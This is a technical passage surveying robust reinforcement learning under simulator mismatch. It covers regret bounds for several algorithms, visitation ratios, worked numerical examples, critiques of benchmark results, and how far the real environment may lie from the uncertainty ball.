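For example, the slow action from earlier reaches the goal (worth 1) with probability 0.7 and a delay (worth 0.5) with probability 0.3, and a fall is worth 0. With ρ = 0.2, nature can multiply a probability by up to 1.25, so the probability of delay rises to 0.375 and the average value drops to 0.8125. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.65, the same worst-case value as before.

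The two factors cancel, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. So no state except the trap is more likely in the worst case than in the simulator, a property that He and colleagues prove for problems with fail states. A state that is rarely visited in the simulator is therefore also rare under the worst kernel, and the learner does not need to know much about it.

Lu and colleagues use this in an algorithm called OPROVI-TV, which covers total variation balls only. After each episode it estimates the transition probabilities from its counts. It then solves the robust Bellman equation backwards from the last step, adding a bonus to state-action pairs that it has seldom tried, and runs the policy that looks best. The algorithm is thus pessimistic about nature's choice within the ball but optimistic about whatever it hasn't yet observed, which makes it explore. Up to constants and logarithms, its regret is

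$$\sqrt{\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\;H^2\,|S||A|\,K}$$

For 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ρ = 0.2, this corresponds to about 20,000/ε² episodes. The best generative-model rate gave the same figure for γ = 0.9, but counted in single samples. Each episode here has ten steps, so the total is ten times as many samples. However, Lu and colleagues also let the kernel differ from step to step, which leaves ten times as many probabilities to learn. Under their assumption, having to explore therefore adds almost nothing to the rate.

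Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the application. Lu and colleagues apply their method to a warehouse where customer demand may differ from demand in the simulator. Once unfilled orders pass a threshold, the warehouse permanently enters an emergency state, which serves as the fail state. The assumption may fit less well for a robot that can get up after a fall, because the right action on the ground still earns some reward in the worst case.

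A user could try to satisfy the condition by adding an artificial fail state. This is harmless in an ordinary MDP, where no transition leads to that state, but in a robust MDP with a total variation ball, nature can send the agent there with probability ρ at every step. The guarantee therefore becomes more pessimistic, and the best policy may change.

Lu and colleagues do use an artificial fail state for a different uncertainty set, in which no probability may exceed the simulator's by more than a fixed factor. The identity above lets OPROVI-TV handle this set, which excludes unseen next states. Their result requires a discount factor no larger than the reciprocal of that fixed factor. If probabilities may rise by a quarter, the discount factor can be at most 0.8, which means looking about five steps ahead.

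### The visitation ratio

Fail states don't help in the same way with chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls. These balls exclude unseen next states but still let nature make rare ones much more common. He and colleagues therefore look for a condition that covers all three balls. For a policy π, let d(s) be the probability that the simulator is in state s at step h, and let q(s) be the same probability under the worst kernel for π. The supremal visitation ratio is the largest value of q/d over all policies, steps and states:

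$$C_{vr}=\sup_{\pi,\,h,\,s}\ \frac{q_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\pi}(s)}$$

In an ordinary MDP the two kernels are the same, so the ratio is 1. For the robot that tips over with probability 0.001, the ratio is at least 201 in the total variation ball of radius 0.2. The same probability can rise to about 0.052 in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.154, a ratio of 52, and to about 0.033 in a chi-square ball of radius 1, a ratio of 33. If the agent reaches a state only after several unlikely events in a row, the ratios for those events multiply.

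He and colleagues' algorithm, ORBIT, also adds exploration bonuses to a robust Bellman update. For total variation, the leading term of its regret is

$$\sqrt{C_{vr}\,|S|^3|A|\,H^4\,K}$$

up to logarithms. The chi-square bound is larger by a factor of 1 + √ρ. The Kullback-Leibler bound has a different form, and it requires a known lower limit on the simulator's positive transition probabilities. He and colleagues prove similar results for a variant in which nature may choose any kernel but pays a penalty for moving away from the simulator's.

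They also prove that, for each of the three balls and any algorithm, there are problems on which the regret is at least of order √(C_vr K). So the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C_vr, and no exploration method can avoid this on every problem. In one family of hard problems, C_vr is 4 to the power of the number of actions. With ten actions that is about a million, which makes the regret about 1,000 times larger than with a ratio of 1. The upper and lower bounds agree only in their dependence on C_vr and K, and the factor |S|³ in the upper bound may be an artifact of the proof.

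To test the effect, He and colleagues built a problem with three steps, six states and ten actions, and used a total variation ball. A parameter β controls how often the simulator visits the important states, and the ratio is 3 + 1/β. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ratio from 13 to 103. With the number of episodes fixed, the learned policy fell further short of the optimal one as the ratio rose. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but one small constructed problem is weak evidence about the exact rate.

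The ratio C_vr is hard to use in practice because computing it requires the simulator's kernel and the worst kernel for every policy. A user can run ORBIT without knowing C_vr, but she then can't tell from the theory how long to run it, and the data contain no evidence of a state that has never come up.

A small ratio is sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary. If the simulator can't reach a fail state from the start but nature can send the agent there, the ratio is infinite, yet OPROVI-TV still learns efficiently. The ratio counts every state, including those where the agent's choice makes no difference.

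### Can the assumption be dropped?

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, claim that it can. Their algorithm, ORVIT (also called RVI-f in the paper), covers chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls. Like OPROVI-TV, it keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each robust value, uses both to set its exploration bonus, and follows the policy with the highest upper estimate. For chi-square, they give a regret bound of

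$$\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)\,|S||A|\,K}$$

up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound. The visitation ratio doesn't appear. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these two divergences handle uncertainty more smoothly than total variation and that rarely visited states don't affect them.

This is difficult to reconcile with He and colleagues' hard problems, and a simple chain of coin flips shows that the chi-square bound can't hold in general. Suppose an episode starts with n fair coin flips. If any flip comes up tails, the agent goes to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. After n heads, it reaches a gate with two buttons, one leading to a final reward of 1 and the other to no reward.

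A coin that always lands heads is at a chi-square divergence of 1 from a fair coin. The worst case in a ball of radius 1 is therefore that every flip lands heads, because the gate is worth less than the safe state. The robust value of a policy is the probability that it presses the right button. But in the simulator the agent reaches the gate only once in 2ⁿ episodes on average, and until then it has to guess which button is right. In at least one of the two versions of the problem, its regret over 2ⁿ episodes is about 0.3 × 2ⁿ or more.

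For n = 60, that is more than 3 × 10¹⁷. The formula gives about 7 × 10¹³ before constants and logarithms, and the gap widens as n grows because the formula increases only like 2^(n/2) times a power of n. The visitation ratio for this chain is 2ⁿ, so He and colleagues' theory correctly classifies it as hard.

The Kullback-Leibler bound avoids this contradiction only because it is so large. Under its square root is a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for a horizon of ten steps. The bound also requires a positive lower limit on the simulator's nonzero transition probabilities, although Ghosh and colleagues present their results as needing no additional assumptions.

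They also compared ORVIT with ORBIT and with a standard non-robust method on the gambler's problem and on Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent can slip into holes. ORVIT had the lowest robust regret on both and needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. Experiments on two problems can't support a bound that is supposed to hold for every problem, though ORVIT may well be the better algorithm on problems of this kind.

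### Larger problems and several agents

The methods described so far keep counts for every state and action. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) handles problems too large for that by using a class of candidate value functions, such as neural networks of a given shape. Its algorithm, RFL-φ, keeps every candidate that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. In each episode it follows the remaining candidate with the highest predicted return, then uses the new data to rule out more candidates. It also fits a second function that gives the numbers in the dual formula for all states and actions at once, which avoids a separate search in every state.

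The regret bound depends on the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension instead of the number of states and actions. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each one can reveal an error that the earlier ones did not. In the tabular case it is at most on the order of the number of state-action pairs, and for a well-chosen function class it can be much smaller.

The results cover total variation, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls. They require that applying the robust Bellman update to a candidate always gives another function in the class, and that the second function can represent the dual numbers accurately. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that the worst kernel never reaches a next state that has zero probability in the simulator. Guaranteeing this for total variation balls requires a further assumption.

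As with ORVIT, the bounds contain no visitation ratio, and the chain of coin flips conflicts with them. In the tabular case with a chi-square ball, the bounds give a number of samples polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and actions, but the chain needs about 2ⁿ episodes. This is probably because the method controls its average error over the states visited in the simulator, while a policy's robust value depends on the errors at the states the worst kernel visits. The visitation ratio of He and colleagues measures how much the average error can grow between the two.

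Each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions to explore. Farhat and colleagues study multi-agent games with total variation and Kullback-Leibler balls. They find that regret can grow in proportion to K when the worst kernel can reach states that the simulator never visits, as it does for a single agent. Even without such states, their lower bound on regret grows with the square root of the product of K and the number of joint actions. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions, so this bound is ten times as large as for one agent with ten actions.

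Lu and colleagues extend OPROVI-TV to a game against one opponent, again assuming that the lowest robust value is zero. Nature and the opponent cannot simply be treated as a single adversary, because the opponent chooses its action without seeing the agent's, while nature's choice of kernel can depend on both actions.

### Learning from a fixed log

A learner that has only a log of transitions from the centre model must be pessimistic in two ways. It assumes the worst kernel in the ball to allow for simulator error, and it lowers its estimates where data are scarce to allow for sampling error. Suppose two actions have the same estimated worst case of 0.70, but the first estimate has a margin of error of 0.01 from 10,000 logged transitions and the second has a margin of 0.5 from four. A learner with a fixed log subtracts the margins and chooses the first action, because 0.69 is better than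 0.20, whereas a learner that can explore adds them and tries the second, which might be worth as much as 1.20. Subtracting margins can't make up for states that are missing from the log, so the guarantees also include conditions on which states the log covers. The weakest of these conditions require it to cover the states that the best robust policy would visit, both in the simulator and under other kernels in the ball. Lu and colleagues list a bound of this type for total variation balls, due to Blanchet and colleagues (2023), in which the number of samples grows in proportion to a coefficient that measures how poorly the log covers those states. Unlike the visitation ratio, this coefficient concerns only the best robust policy, so the log can omit states that only worse policies would visit.

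## What the guarantee promises on deployment, and what tests have found

The guarantee for a robust policy has one condition, that the real kernel P lies in the ball. The policy then earns at least its robust value on average in reality:

$$P\in\mathcal U\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi}_{P}(s)\;\ge\;\min_{P'\in\,\mathcal U}V^{\pi}_{P'}(s)$$

A policy's robust value is its lowest value over the set of models, so it is a floor on the policy's value in every model in the set. This holds however the policy was found, even if it was trained on the simulator without regard to robustness. Robust training looks for the policy with the highest floor.

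With a rectangular uncertainty set, the real kernel has to stay within the radius only for the actions the policy takes in the states it reaches, because other transitions don't affect the policy's value. If the simulator is badly wrong about sharp braking, for example, the guaranteed minimum value still holds for a policy that never brakes sharply.

A learner with a finite sample can only estimate the floor, and the proof for REVI accounts for the estimate's upward bias. If the learner draws as many samples as Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem requires, the robust value it computes minus ε is a valid floor with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

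### What the floor leaves out

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.9 per step at reduced speed, with γ = 0.99. In the simulator it never breaks. The engineer trusts the simulator at reduced speed, but at full speed she uses a total variation ball of radius 0.01, which allows a breakdown probability of up to 0.01 per step. A broken machine earns nothing from then on.

| Real chance of breaking per step at full speed | Full speed earns | Reduced speed earns |
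|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.0005 | 95.3 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 90 |
| 0.005 | 66.9 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 90 |

An ordinary learner chooses full speed, which has a floor of about 50, while a robust learner chooses reduced speed, which has a floor of 90. The robust learner does about 40 better at the edge of the ball, but 10 worse if the simulator is exactly right.

Every row of the table satisfies the guarantee, including the three in which the robust policy is the worse choice. The floor depends on the ball, not on where reality lies within it, so the engineer can't use it to work out how far her policy is from the best one for her actual machine. She could find out only by measuring the breakage rate, and in this example the decision depends on whether that rate is above or below about 0.0011.

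### How far an ordinary policy can fall

There are also general limits on how much a simulator's errors can change the value of a policy. Take a fixed policy and suppose that the real next-state distributions differ from the simulator's by at most ρ in total variation at every state-action pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the policy takes action a in state s, the difference between its real value and its simulated value there is

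$$V_P(s)-V_{P^\circ}(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[V_P(s')-V_{P^\circ}(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)\big]V_{P^\circ}(s')$$

Let Δ be the largest difference at any state. The first term is at most γΔ. The second is at most γρ/(1 − γ), because moving ρ of the probability changes an average by at most ρ times the spread of the values, and no spread exceeds 1/(1 − γ). So Δ is at most γΔ + γρ/(1 − γ), which rearranges to

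$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, this bound is 99, out of a maximum value of 100. It therefore doesn't rule out losing nearly all of the value to an error of one percentage point per step.

The bound is too pessimistic because it charges for a fresh disaster at every step, even in runs that an earlier error has already ruined. A coupling argument avoids the double charge. Imagine running the policy in the simulator and in reality side by side, and linking the two random draws so that the next states agree as often as possible. While both copies are in the same state, they take the same action and earn the same reward, and they separate at the next step with probability at most ρ. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ρ)^t. Once they have separated, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Adding this up gives

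$$\Delta\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\rho)^t\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}$$

With the same numbers, the result is about 50. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the machine at full speed reaches this one exactly. It earns 100 in the simulator and 50.25 when it breaks with probability 0.01.

| ρ, with γ = 0.99 | First bound | Coupling bound |
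|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The bounds nearly agree when ρ is much smaller than 1 − γ, because two errors in one run are then rare. The first bound becomes useless when the simulator makes about one error per horizon. By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 2ρ² fits inside the total variation ball of radius ρ, so the row for ρ = 0.01 also covers a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.0002.

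The simulator's best policy loses at most the coupling bound, B, when it is used in reality, so its floor is at most B below its simulated value. The best robust policy can't have a floor above that simulated value, so robust training raises the floor by at most B. With an error of 1 in 10,000 at every pair, the gain is less than 1 point in 100, and robust training is hardly worth the trouble. With an error of 1 in 100, the gain can be large. In the machine example, the floor rises by nearly 40.

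B also limits how far both policies can fall short of the best policy for the real environment. The best policy's real value is at most B above the best simulated value, and the ordinary policy's real value is at most B below it, so the ordinary policy falls short by at most 2B. The same limit applies to the robust policy, because its guaranteed minimum is at least as high. At ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, 2B is about 99.5, which is too large to give any useful assurance that either policy is close to the best.

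### A non-robust policy at its worst

Panaganti and Kalathil argue formally for robust policies using an example with two states and two candidate kernels. In state 0, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move right into state 1 for a reward of about −1. In state 1, moving right earns 1. Under the simulator's kernel, the agent then remains in state 1 and can earn 1 at every step. Under the other kernel, it falls back to state 0 and must take the negative reward again to return to state 1.

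At γ = 0.99, always moving right is worth 98 in the simulator and about −0.5 under the other kernel, where each reward of 1 comes one step after the penalty needed to earn it. Staying put is worth 0 under both. The robust policy stays put, giving up 98 in the simulator to avoid a loss of about 0.5 under the other kernel.

Panaganti and Kalathil conclude that the worst case of a non-robust policy can be as bad, in order of magnitude, as that of a random one. The gap between the worst-case values of the robust and non-robust policies grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is as fast as any gap between values can grow, but the constant in their proof is γ/198. The proof also uses two transition kernels that are as far apart as possible. Moving right from state 1 has a deterministic outcome under each kernel, and the outcomes differ, so the total variation distance is 1. A total variation ball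 around the first kernel that is wide enough to include the second therefore includes every kernel.

The conclusion still holds with a small ball and a better constant. In the machine example, where the radius is 0.01, raising γ to 0.999 gives a floor of 91 for full speed and a value of 900 for reduced speed. As γ approaches 1, the floor for full speed never exceeds 100, while the value of reduced speed grows without limit.

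### The gambler and the frozen lake

Experimenters usually test robust policies in a copy of the simulator with one or two settings changed. They therefore have full control over the mismatch and know the "real" environment before they choose the radius.

Panaganti and Kalathil use two small benchmarks. In the gambler's problem, the learner trains with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, then plays 1,000 games with each of several other coins. As the chance of heads drops, the ordinary policy's share of wins falls sharply, while the robust policy's falls less.

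A short calculation explains the pattern and shows how much performance is lost by being robust. Without discounting, a gambler who starts with $50 does best to bet $1 at a time if the coin favours her, so that her advantage accumulates, and to stake everything at once if the coin is against her, before the disadvantage accumulates. The chi-square ball of radius 0.2 includes coins whose chance of winning is as low as about 0.38, so the exact robust policy is the one for a 0.38 coin.

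| Real probability of heads | Wins with $1 bets (ordinary) | Wins with one $50 bet (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | more than 0.999 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | less than 0.001 | 0.4 |

The floor of 0.38 is informative here, because the chance of winning with a 0.4 coin is close to it. If the simulator is right, however, the robust policy has a 60% chance of winning when a near-certain win was available. Robust behaviour also need not look cautious, since in this problem it means betting everything.

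The second benchmark is an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake. In the simulator, the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.4. The tests reduce this to 0.2 and sometimes replace the chosen action with a random one. Panaganti and Kalathil report that the robust policies, with a total variation radius of 0.7 and a chi-square radius of 0.35, do consistently better than the ordinary one.

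These results are not evidence about the guarantee. If the agent otherwise slips sideways, as in the game's default design, the test environments are never more than 0.25 from the simulator in total variation, so a radius of 0.7 easily contains them. But that radius also allows environments that send the agent into a hole with an extra probability of 0.7 at every move, and the goal is at least 14 moves away. The guaranteed chance of success is therefore below 0.3¹⁴, or one in 20 million, and any policy that ever reaches the goal will beat that. The chi-square ball excludes the test environments at any radius, because a random action can move the agent backwards, which the simulator never does. The robust policy did better with this ball too, but without a guarantee.

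Panaganti and Kalathil also tried choosing the radius by experiment. They computed a policy for each total variation radius from 0.1 to 1.6, tested each policy in 1,000 games on the test environment, and found that the policy for 1.2 won most often. But the distance as they define it can't exceed 1, so every radius of 1 or more gives the same uncertainty set. Either their program measured distance on another scale, such as the sum of absolute differences, or 1.2 beat the other radii of 1 or more by chance. An engineer who used this method would have to run the candidate policies on the real machine, which training in a simulator is meant to avoid.

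### Robust tree search

Recent work applies robustness to Monte Carlo tree search, which plans each decision by simulating many possible futures and spending most of its effort on the promising ones. The algorithm of Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, takes a worst case at every node of the tree, with a fixed radius of 0.5. On their version of Frozen Lake, with a planner that assumes a slip probability of 0.3, they report these success rates over 100 random seeds:

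| Real slip probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Chi-square | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 48% | 32% | 28% | 20% |

In the column for a slip probability of 0.3, the planner's model is correct. A robust planner should do no better than an ordinary one there, yet the chi-square version succeeds three and a half times as often as ordinary search. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty may encourage more reliable decisions even without a mismatch. A simpler reading is that ordinary search fell far short of the best policy for its own model, since a policy with a 35% success rate existed. If so, the comparison is little help in measuring how much performance robustness sacrifices. The benefit of robustness is also unclear,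 because the chi-square version's advantage shrinks as reality gets harsher than the model, to about two and a half times the success rate of ordinary search at a slip probability of 0.5.

The weak result for total variation is expected from the theory. With a radius of 0.5, nature can end the run with probability one half at every step, so the planner looks only about two steps ahead.

Dam and colleagues also test the gambler's problem and find that robust planners keep a steadier success rate as the coin's odds change. They attribute this to smaller bets that preserve capital. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the exact solution for the chi-square ball, which is to make a single large bet from $50. In a third test, about when to exercise a stock option, ordinary search plans for a 0.5 chance of a price rise. Its average reward drops from about 5 to almost 0 when the real chance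 is 0.8, while the reward of the robust versions stays roughly level.

Massas and Indelman compare their own robust tree search with this method and with ordinary search on a 16 × 16 Frozen Lake. The real slip probability is always 0.05, but the planner assumes a higher one. They adjust the ball's radius to this mismatch, using the true environment to do so. With a lookahead of 11 steps, their planner keeps a nearly maximal return up to an assumed slip probability of 0.5, while the returns of the other two methods fall sharply. At 0.6 its return falls too, which they attribute to excessive caution because the ball has to be very large.

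This is a fair test of what a robust planner can do with a well-chosen radius, but an engineer in the field would have to choose the radius without knowing the right value. The real lake is also less slippery than the model, which is less worrying than the reverse. And since the competitors search the tree differently, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ball from the effect of a better search. Massas and Indelman's planner is clearly faster on large grids. It takes 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision whether the grid has a hundred states or a million, whereas the algorithm of Dam and colleagues goes from 2 milliseconds to nearly 12 seconds.

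### Simulated robots

Robots have continuous states, and their simulators are often deterministic, so chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls are little use. Methods for robots therefore tend to measure error by the distance between states, as a Wasserstein ball does, or between physical parameters.

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) add robustness to an agent after training. The agent has already learned a model of its environment and an estimate of each state's value. Before each action, the method simulates several futures in the learned model. It shifts every predicted next state, by up to a set radius, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value, and then picks the action that does best under these shifted predictions. The user can change the radius at any time without retraining.

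Herremans and colleagues tested this in simulation, on an arm and a one-legged hopper. They altered the arm's damping and gear ratio, and the hopper's torso mass and friction, and ran five separately trained agents for 20 episodes each. The method reduced the loss of performance in every case. On the hopper, planning ahead without the shifts often brought no improvement, so the gain came from the pessimism. On the arm, ordinary planning accounted for a good part of the gain.

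When the hopper's mass changed, performance was stable for radii between 0.045 and 0.075 and worse at 0.12. The method also runs several learned models and stops looking ahead when they disagree. Without this check, performance on the arm fell below that of the unmodified agent. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee. Their method lowers the agent's ordinary value estimates, which describe the undisturbed environment, and beyond one step of lookahead this is no longer the robust Bellman update.

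*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) applies the pessimism during training. The ball contains values of the simulator's parameters, such as friction, rather than probabilities. For small errors, the worst case over this ball is approximately the ordinary value minus a penalty, which equals the radius times the sensitivity of the expected value to the parameters. The learner can therefore subtract the penalty at each update instead of searching for the worst case. If it has no access to the parameters, it treats each observed next state as the centre of a small cloud of possible states and penalises sensitivity to where that centre lies. A refined version also stretches the ball in the directions that affect the value most.

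Zhang and colleagues compared the refined version with an ordinary agent on six simulated tasks. The score is the average return as one physical setting varies over a range. Some of the results are:

| Task | Setting varied | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | pole mass | 155 | 193 |
| Walking on four legs | contact friction | 684 | 970 |
| Walking on four legs | joint damping | 676 | 785 |
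| Standing on two legs | torso length | 614 | 624 |
| Standing on two legs | joint damping | 607 | 515 |

The robust agent had the best average rank on each of these tasks. It did worse in the last row, but both scores there have margins of more than 100, so the difference may be chance. Some of the gain may have little to do with uncertainty sets. A standard penalty on large network weights, which uses no uncertainty set, scored 907 on four-legged walking under varying friction.

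### A physical robot

Zhang and colleagues also transferred their agents to a Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They trained one agent with the penalty and one without it, both in a simulator with a single fixed group of settings, whereas engineers more often use domain randomisation for such transfers. They then ran each agent on the robot for 50 trials without further training.

In simulation, both agents learned to stand and walk almost optimally, so the penalty seems to have hurt performance little on these tasks. On the robot, the agent without the penalty failed to stand up, while the robust agent stood about as well as it had in simulation. When walking was tested, the agent without the penalty hardly moved its legs. The robust agent bent and moved all four legs and picked up some speed, but did much worse than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy and delayed estimates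 of position and velocity, and physical parameters that differed from the simulator's.

This result is more persuasive than a larger gain in an altered simulator, because the mismatch was real and had not been designed to fit the method. But the experiment covered only one robot and two tasks, and it compared returns with and without a penalty rather than testing the guarantee. Testing the guarantee would require showing from measurements that the robot's transitions lie within the ball, computing the floor, and checking the average return against it.

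## When the real environment lies outside the ball

The floor on a policy's return is guaranteed only if the real kernel lies in the ball, and the papers on learning from a simulator assume that it does. In the 2022 paper on mismatched generative models, Li and colleagues assume that the real transition probabilities satisfy some constraint around the simulator's and that the learner knows this constraint. ORBIT, the algorithm of He and colleagues, takes the radius as an input. Neither algorithm checks that the real kernel lies in the ball, and neither could do so from simulator data alone.

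### Two buildings, one simulator

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. In the simulator, each door opens with probability 0.5. In building A, the left door opens with probability 0.8 and the right with 0.2, and in building B these probabilities are reversed. A learner that has only the simulator gets the same data whichever building the robot will work in, so it chooses the left door with the same probability q in both. It falls short of the best choice by 0.6(1 − q) in A and by 0.6q in B. The two shortfalls add up to 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more.

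Both buildings are at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the simulator, so a ball of radius 0.3 contains them but a ball of radius 0.1 doesn't. The simulator's samples would look the same even if the real building matched the simulator exactly, so no statistical test on those samples can show whether a radius of 0.1 is enough.

The choice of radius can determine which action the learner chooses. In a toy example by Li and colleagues, one action has the better worst case when the possible perturbation is small, and the other does once it exceeds 0.02. The learner can take 20,000 samples from the simulator without learning whether the real perturbation exceeds 0.02.

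Randomising the simulator doesn't solve this problem. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a study of robots that catch objects, splits deployment error into an estimation error, which comes from training on finitely many simulated settings, and a transfer error, which comes from the difference between the simulated and real distributions of those settings. More simulation reduces only the estimation error. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method that learns to estimate the size of the gap during training. By the argument above, such an estimate needs information from outside the simulator.

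Even real data can be uninformative if the wrong policy collects them. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) construct two real environments that both lie within ε_sim of the same simulator, for any ε_sim up to ½. A certain policy explores the simulator thoroughly, but a learner that runs it in reality can't tell the two environments apart, however long it runs it. In one of them, the learner's final policy is worse than the optimal policy by at least ε_sim.

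### What a larger radius costs

An engineer who can't determine the radius may make it larger. Suppose a rover can drive to a far rock worth 1, ten moves away, or to a near rock worth 0.6, three moves away. It can also analyse the soil where it stands, which is worth 0.3 and carries no risk. No move ever fails in the simulator. In the worst case within a total variation ball of radius ρ, each move strands the rover with probability ρ, so the worst-case expected values of the three options are (1 − ρ)¹⁰, 0.6(1 − ρ)³ and 0.3 respectively.

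| Radius | Robust choice | Floor | Return if 2% of moves fail | Return if 8% of moves fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far rock | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | far rock | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 0.08 | near rock | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | near rock | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | soil | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If 8% of moves fail in the real environment, the engineer who chose a radius of 0.05 expects at least 0.60 and gets 0.43. A radius of 0.3 is safe in both columns, but at a 2% failure rate it gives up more than half of what the rover could have earned. Raising the radius from 0.08 to 0.2 changes only the floor, because the rover still drives to the same rock.

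*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern in a simulated one-legged hopper. It tested radii from 1 to 50, on its own scale, under three levels of added noise. A small radius was enough at the lowest noise level, but at the highest, a radius of 1 gave poor results and a radius of 20 or 50 restored performance. The experimenters could see which radius matched the noise because they had set the noise themselves.

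If the real environment lies slightly outside a total variation ball, the policy's return can fall only slightly below the floor. Suppose the real kernel is up to ρ + η away from the simulator at each state-action pair. Then some kernel on the straight line between the two lies in the ball and is at most η away from the real one. The coupling bound for deployment, with η in place of ρ, therefore limits how far the return can fall below the floor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 1 point out of 100 for η = 0.0001 and about 50 for η = 0.01.

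The same calculation helps with chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls. If the real environment has a 0.0001 chance of producing a next state that the simulator never produces, it lies outside these balls at every radius. But if the real environment otherwise behaves like a member of the ball, the policy loses at most that 1 point. The harm from being outside the ball can therefore range from negligible to severe, depending on the total variation distance to the nearest member.

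### One wrong state and action

A simulator that is wrong at just one state-action pair may save a learner almost none of the real episodes it would otherwise need. Jiang (2018) proves this in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, for a learner that has a simulator and can also run episodes in the real environment. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability.) The number of real episodes can grow with the total number of states, because the learner doesn't know which pair is wrong.

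Jiang illustrates this with a grid world in which a wall with one gate separates the agent from the reward. An episode ends if the agent runs into the wall. The simulator's only error is that its wall has no gate. The agent still has to try the wall piece by piece to find the gate. If there are 1,000 pieces, this takes about 500 episodes on average, as many as without a simulator.

The guarantee still holds in this example, because reality is better than the simulator and no policy earns less than its simulated value. But every simulated value is zero, so the guarantee is useless.

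Jiang requires the simulator to be "always optimistic". Whichever combination of its errors the learner corrects, the best value in the corrected simulator must be at least the best real value. Requiring this only before any corrections isn't enough, because the simulator could have its only gate in the wrong place. Once the learner had tried that gate and corrected the error, it would be back to a wall with no gate. A simulator that has the real gate and three false ones meets Jiang's condition, and the learner then needs at most four tries.

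Jiang gives two algorithms for which the number of real episodes doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The first works as follows:

1. Find the best policy in the simulator and run it in reality.
2. If it earns about as much as the simulator predicted, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep running it and record where each action leads. Once some state-action pair has enough records, replace the simulator's probabilities there with the observed frequencies.
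4. Return to the first step.

The second algorithm is for a simulator that the user can't edit. When the agent takes an action whose outcome the simulator is known from real data to mispredict, the algorithm ends the simulated episode with no further reward. Later policies tend to avoid that action, even if it is a good one. For example, a simulator might wrongly show the agent jumping straight from the only gate to the reward. The algorithm would then block that gate, and its guarantee would become vacuous.

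If the simulator isn't always optimistic, the first algorithm still finds a policy whose value is within ε of a weaker target. Each partial correction of the simulator has an optimal value, and the target is the lowest of these. The second algorithm has a similar target, but with actions blocked instead of corrected.

With n wrong pairs, episodes of H steps and total reward between 0 and 1, the numbers of real episodes are, up to constants and logarithms,

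$$\frac{n\,(n+\log\frac1\delta)\,H^4}{\varepsilon^3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n\,(n+\log\frac1\delta)\,H^2}{\varepsilon^3}$$

For five wrong pairs, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, these come to about 400 million and 4 million. The definition of "wrong" is also strict. In this example, a pair counts as wrong for the first algorithm if its total variation error exceeds 0.0001, and for the second if it exceeds 0.002. An incorrect friction coefficient would probably make almost every braking action wrong. Jiang acknowledges that assuming few wrong pairs can be unrealistic when there are very many states, and offers a looser definition that counts only errors affecting the relevant values.

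The learner also has to alternate between the simulator and reality. Jiang proves that no algorithm that collects all its real data without first consulting the simulator can achieve such a bound, even when the simulator is always optimistic. Li and colleagues object that collecting any data in the real environment is too risky in many applications.

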